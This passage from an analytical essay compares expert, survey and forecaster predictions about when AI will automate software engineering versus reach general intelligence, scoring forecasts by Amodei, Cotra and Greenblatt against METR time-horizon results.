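The forecast covered roughly a decade or two, so it runs until about 2033. Ranking programmers as easier to automate than developers looks sensible so far, because coding has proved easier to automate than deciding what to build. But agents now write code for developers as well as programmers. The model gave application developers the same odds of automation as fine artists, and a forecaster today would be very unlikely to do the same.

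### Separate dates for coding and for general AI

Anyone who accepts the necessity claim should give nearly the same date for automated software work and for general AI. Surveys give a rough idea of whether AI researchers think this way. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They forecast when AI would reach 32 specific milestones and, separately, "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They expected AI to reach 20 of the milestones within ten years, but gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance within 45 years.

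AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a rerun with 2,778 researchers and almost identical questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that they gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to build a payment processing site from scratch without help by 2028. They gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2047, so the two 50% dates are at least 19 years apart.

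This gap suggests that most respondents didn't think building such a site required machines to match people at everything. But it doesn't show that they rejected the necessity claim. A payment site is one project, with many existing examples to learn from. High-level machine intelligence is also a much stricter standard than general intelligence, since a machine could be as versatile as an ordinary adult and still be worse at surgery than the best human surgeon.

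The dates also depend heavily on wording. The survey's 50% date was 2047 when it asked about AI being able to do every task, but 2116 when it asked about AI being able to fully automate all occupations. Since two nearly identical questions produced answers 69 years apart, it is risky to read much into a difference of 19 years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, had a similar gap. The median expert expected AI to succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks by 2030. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, said 2028, and the public said 2037. For AGI, the median dates were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming it arrives this century. The institute's definition of AGI requires beating a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation,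 so again much of the gap may come from how demanding that definition is.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published *AI 2027*, has tried to name the steps in between. It distinguishes an *automated coder*, which could replace all the coding staff of an AI company, from a *top-expert-dominating AI*, which would match the best human experts at almost every cognitive task. A defender of the necessity claim could accept both milestones by saying that an automated coder would already have general intelligence, but less of it. The distinction rules out only the view that coding requires expert ability at everything.

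Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and writes for Planned Obsolescence, forecast when AI will reach a milestone called *parity*. AI reaches parity in a field when an organisation would do better to fire all the people working in it than to go back to the AI of 2020. Redwood Research gives their median forecasts as of spring 2026. For AI research and development, Cotra's is early 2030 and Greenblatt's is early 2031. For everything needed to build and maintain AI systems, including mining and manufacturing, Cotra's is mid-2032 and Greenblatt's is late 2034, though his version also includes winning wars.

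Subtracting one milestone's median date from another's usually overstates the time between them. Greenblatt's medians for research parity and top-expert-dominating AI are about three and a half years apart, but he expects the second to follow the first within about 1.75 years if research parity comes before 2035.

A chart of median forecasts can show automated coding arriving long before general AI even when its author expects one to follow soon after the other. Suppose that reaching an automated coder has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten, and that getting from there to general AI has the same odds, independent of the first step. The median for each step is one year. But there is only a 36% chance that both steps are quick, so the median for reaching general AI is 11 years. Subtracting the medians gives a gap of ten years, even though the second step will probably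 take one year.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, builds coding into its definition. Its long-running question on the first general AI system has required one system to pass four tests:

- hold a two-hour conversation that passes for a person's
- assemble a model car from its instructions
- answer exam questions in many subjects
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

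These criteria assume that a general AI can program, which is the converse of the claim that only a general AI can. They also make the question's date a poor choice for *A*. Defenders of the necessity claim think that tickets require broad reasoning but not robotics, and a system could have that reasoning years before any robot built the car.

### Amodei's forecast for 2026

At Davos, Amodei said that "we might be six to 12 months away" from models doing most, maybe all, of what software engineers do from end to end. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) dates the session to 20 January, so the window opened on 20 July 2026 and closes on 20 January 2027. He began the sentence with "I think, I don't know" and gave no probability, so the forecast will be hard to score even after the window closes.

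In the interview with Patel soon afterwards, Amodei complained that people confuse several different forecasts. He set them out roughly as follows:

1. AI writes 90% of the lines of code.
2. AI writes all of them.
3. AI does 90% of today's software engineering tasks from end to end, including setting up systems, testing features and writing memos.
4. AI does all of those tasks.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

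The Davos forecast concerns the third or fourth step. Amodei thinks the fifth will come too, but says engineers could still have higher-level work at the fourth.

In March 2025, he had forecast the first step, expecting AI to write 90% of code within three to six months. In the interview he said that this had happened at Anthropic and at some of its customers. When the six months were up, Greenblatt judged that the forecast had not come true, though he found the situation complicated. By January 2026, Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, was telling Fortune (2026) that "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code was AI-generated, but that is one executive's impression of his own company's product. HNGN, a news site, put the share at other software companies at 25% to 40% without saying who made the estimates.

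The share of code lines written by AI matters less than it seems. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argues that AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value, which raises the share without adding much useful output. It guesses that AI makes engineers less than twice as productive at a company where it writes 90% of the code. In early 2026, Amodei estimated that coding models sped up work overall by 15% to 20%, compared with about 5% six months earlier.

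By early October 2026, no public evidence showed that AI was doing most of engineers' work from end to end. Firms that adopted agents were producing more code without resolving significantly more tickets, though most of that data predates the forecast window. Anthropic may be further along than other companies, but outsiders can't check. The forecast looks unlikely to come true for the industry as a whole, though it has three months left.

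The verdict may also depend on what the job includes. Patel argued that an engineer's work involves things nobody can check automatically, such as long memos about where a project should go. Amodei replied that these are part of the company's job, not the engineer's. The more narrowly the job is defined, the sooner AI can do all of it. If deciding what to build isn't part of the job, the forecast can come true while people still do the part of the work that Brooks considered hardest.

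### Cotra's and Greenblatt's forecasts

Cotra's forecasts are easier to score because they have numbers. On 14 January 2026 she gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In the Planned Obsolescence post she called her forecast much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours. Getting from 12 hours to 100 by the end of the year would take about three doublings, or one every three to four months.

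Nobody can yet say which of the two numbers was better, because METR's lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview is compatible with both. Cotra had warned that her colleagues might struggle to write tasks that would stay hard enough through the year. She also gave full automation of AI research in 2026 about a 10% chance, and thought that predicting even full automation of software engineering would require an aggressive reading of the evidence.

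Greenblatt made a more detailed forecast in late 2025, when Anthropic was predicting "powerful AI", better than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he gave this a chance of about 6%. He also worked out what would have to happen along the way if Anthropic was right:

| By | Speed-up for research engineers | Engineering tasks that AI usually completes, in human time |
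|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | One day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | Virtually all of them |

To compare these targets with METR's results, Greenblatt suggested halving METR's horizon, because real tasks inside a company are harder than test tasks. That reduces Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to six, a little short of the one-day target for March. The June target of two working weeks, or 80 hours, would need a horizon of 160 hours on METR's tasks, ten times the longest horizon those tasks can reliably measure.

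The speed-ups are harder to check, because Amodei's 15% to 20% was for work as a whole. If engineering is a third of the work, making engineers 1.8 times as fast speeds up the whole by 17%, by the same arithmetic Brooks used for his perfect tool. Amodei's estimate could therefore be consistent with the target for March, but doesn't confirm it.

Greenblatt expected slower progress than occurred. He thought AI would succeed more often than not on tasks that take an engineer a full working day by early 2027. Under his halving rule, Mythos Preview had probably reached that level by May 2026. METR's older trend, which he cited against Anthropic, implied a 16-hour horizon at the end of 2026, so AI reached it more than seven months early. In spring 2026, he raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to 26%.

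That doesn't make Anthropic right. A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score,

(probability given − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Greenblatt takes Anthropic's prediction to mean about 50%, and says that mid-2027 would be a fair time to judge it. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by then, his 6% will score 0.004 and Anthropic's 50% will score 0.25. If it has, he will score 0.88 and Anthropic will still score 0.25. Someone can be too slow about the intermediate steps and still win on the final one.

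### Which misses bear on the necessity claim

Most of these errors are about speed. If automation arrives later than forecast, that is weak evidence for the necessity claim, because a delay was likely whether or not the claim is true. In the two-year row of the first table, general AI has a 3% chance, and automation has a 15% chance if the claim is false. If nothing happens in those two years, someone who was 50% confident in the claim should become only about 53% confident. If machines do take over the work, that person's confidence should fall to about 17%.

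The fall depends on having been right about *A*. A defender could instead conclude that general AI came sooner than expected, but would need evidence from outside software to support that.

| Forecast | What went wrong, or might | Does it bear on the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne: 4.2% for application developers | Agents took over much of the coding sooner than the figure suggests | Hardly, because the model never measured general intelligence |
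| Cotra: a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 | Probably too low | No, because a longer horizon fits both a narrow system and a general one |
| Greenblatt: a horizon about 4 times as long on easily checked tasks as on METR's | He now thinks about 20 times | Slightly against it, because skill at checkable work ran well ahead of judgement |
| Amodei: most or all of engineers' work by January 2027 | May not happen in time | Hardly, if it fails. If it succeeds, that depends on what else the system can do |

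Greenblatt's error is the most informative of these because it concerns the difference between checkable and uncheckable work, not only how fast AI improves. If software skill came only from general intelligence, we would expect AI performance on both kinds of work to improve at more similar rates. But checkable projects are not whole tickets, so someone could still argue that the rest of the ticket requires general intelligence.

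None of these forecasters predicted software work and general ability together in a way that could test whether the first requires the second. A useful question would be whether, by the end of 2028, some AI system will resolve 90% of the tickets at a company its developers didn't choose, to the standard of the company's own engineers, while scoring below the average adult on a test of learning that involves no code. Someone who is confident that software development requires general intelligence should put the chance close to zero. Someone who thinks narrower abilities are enough should put it higher, though it could still be fairly low because developers may never build a system with such uneven abilities.
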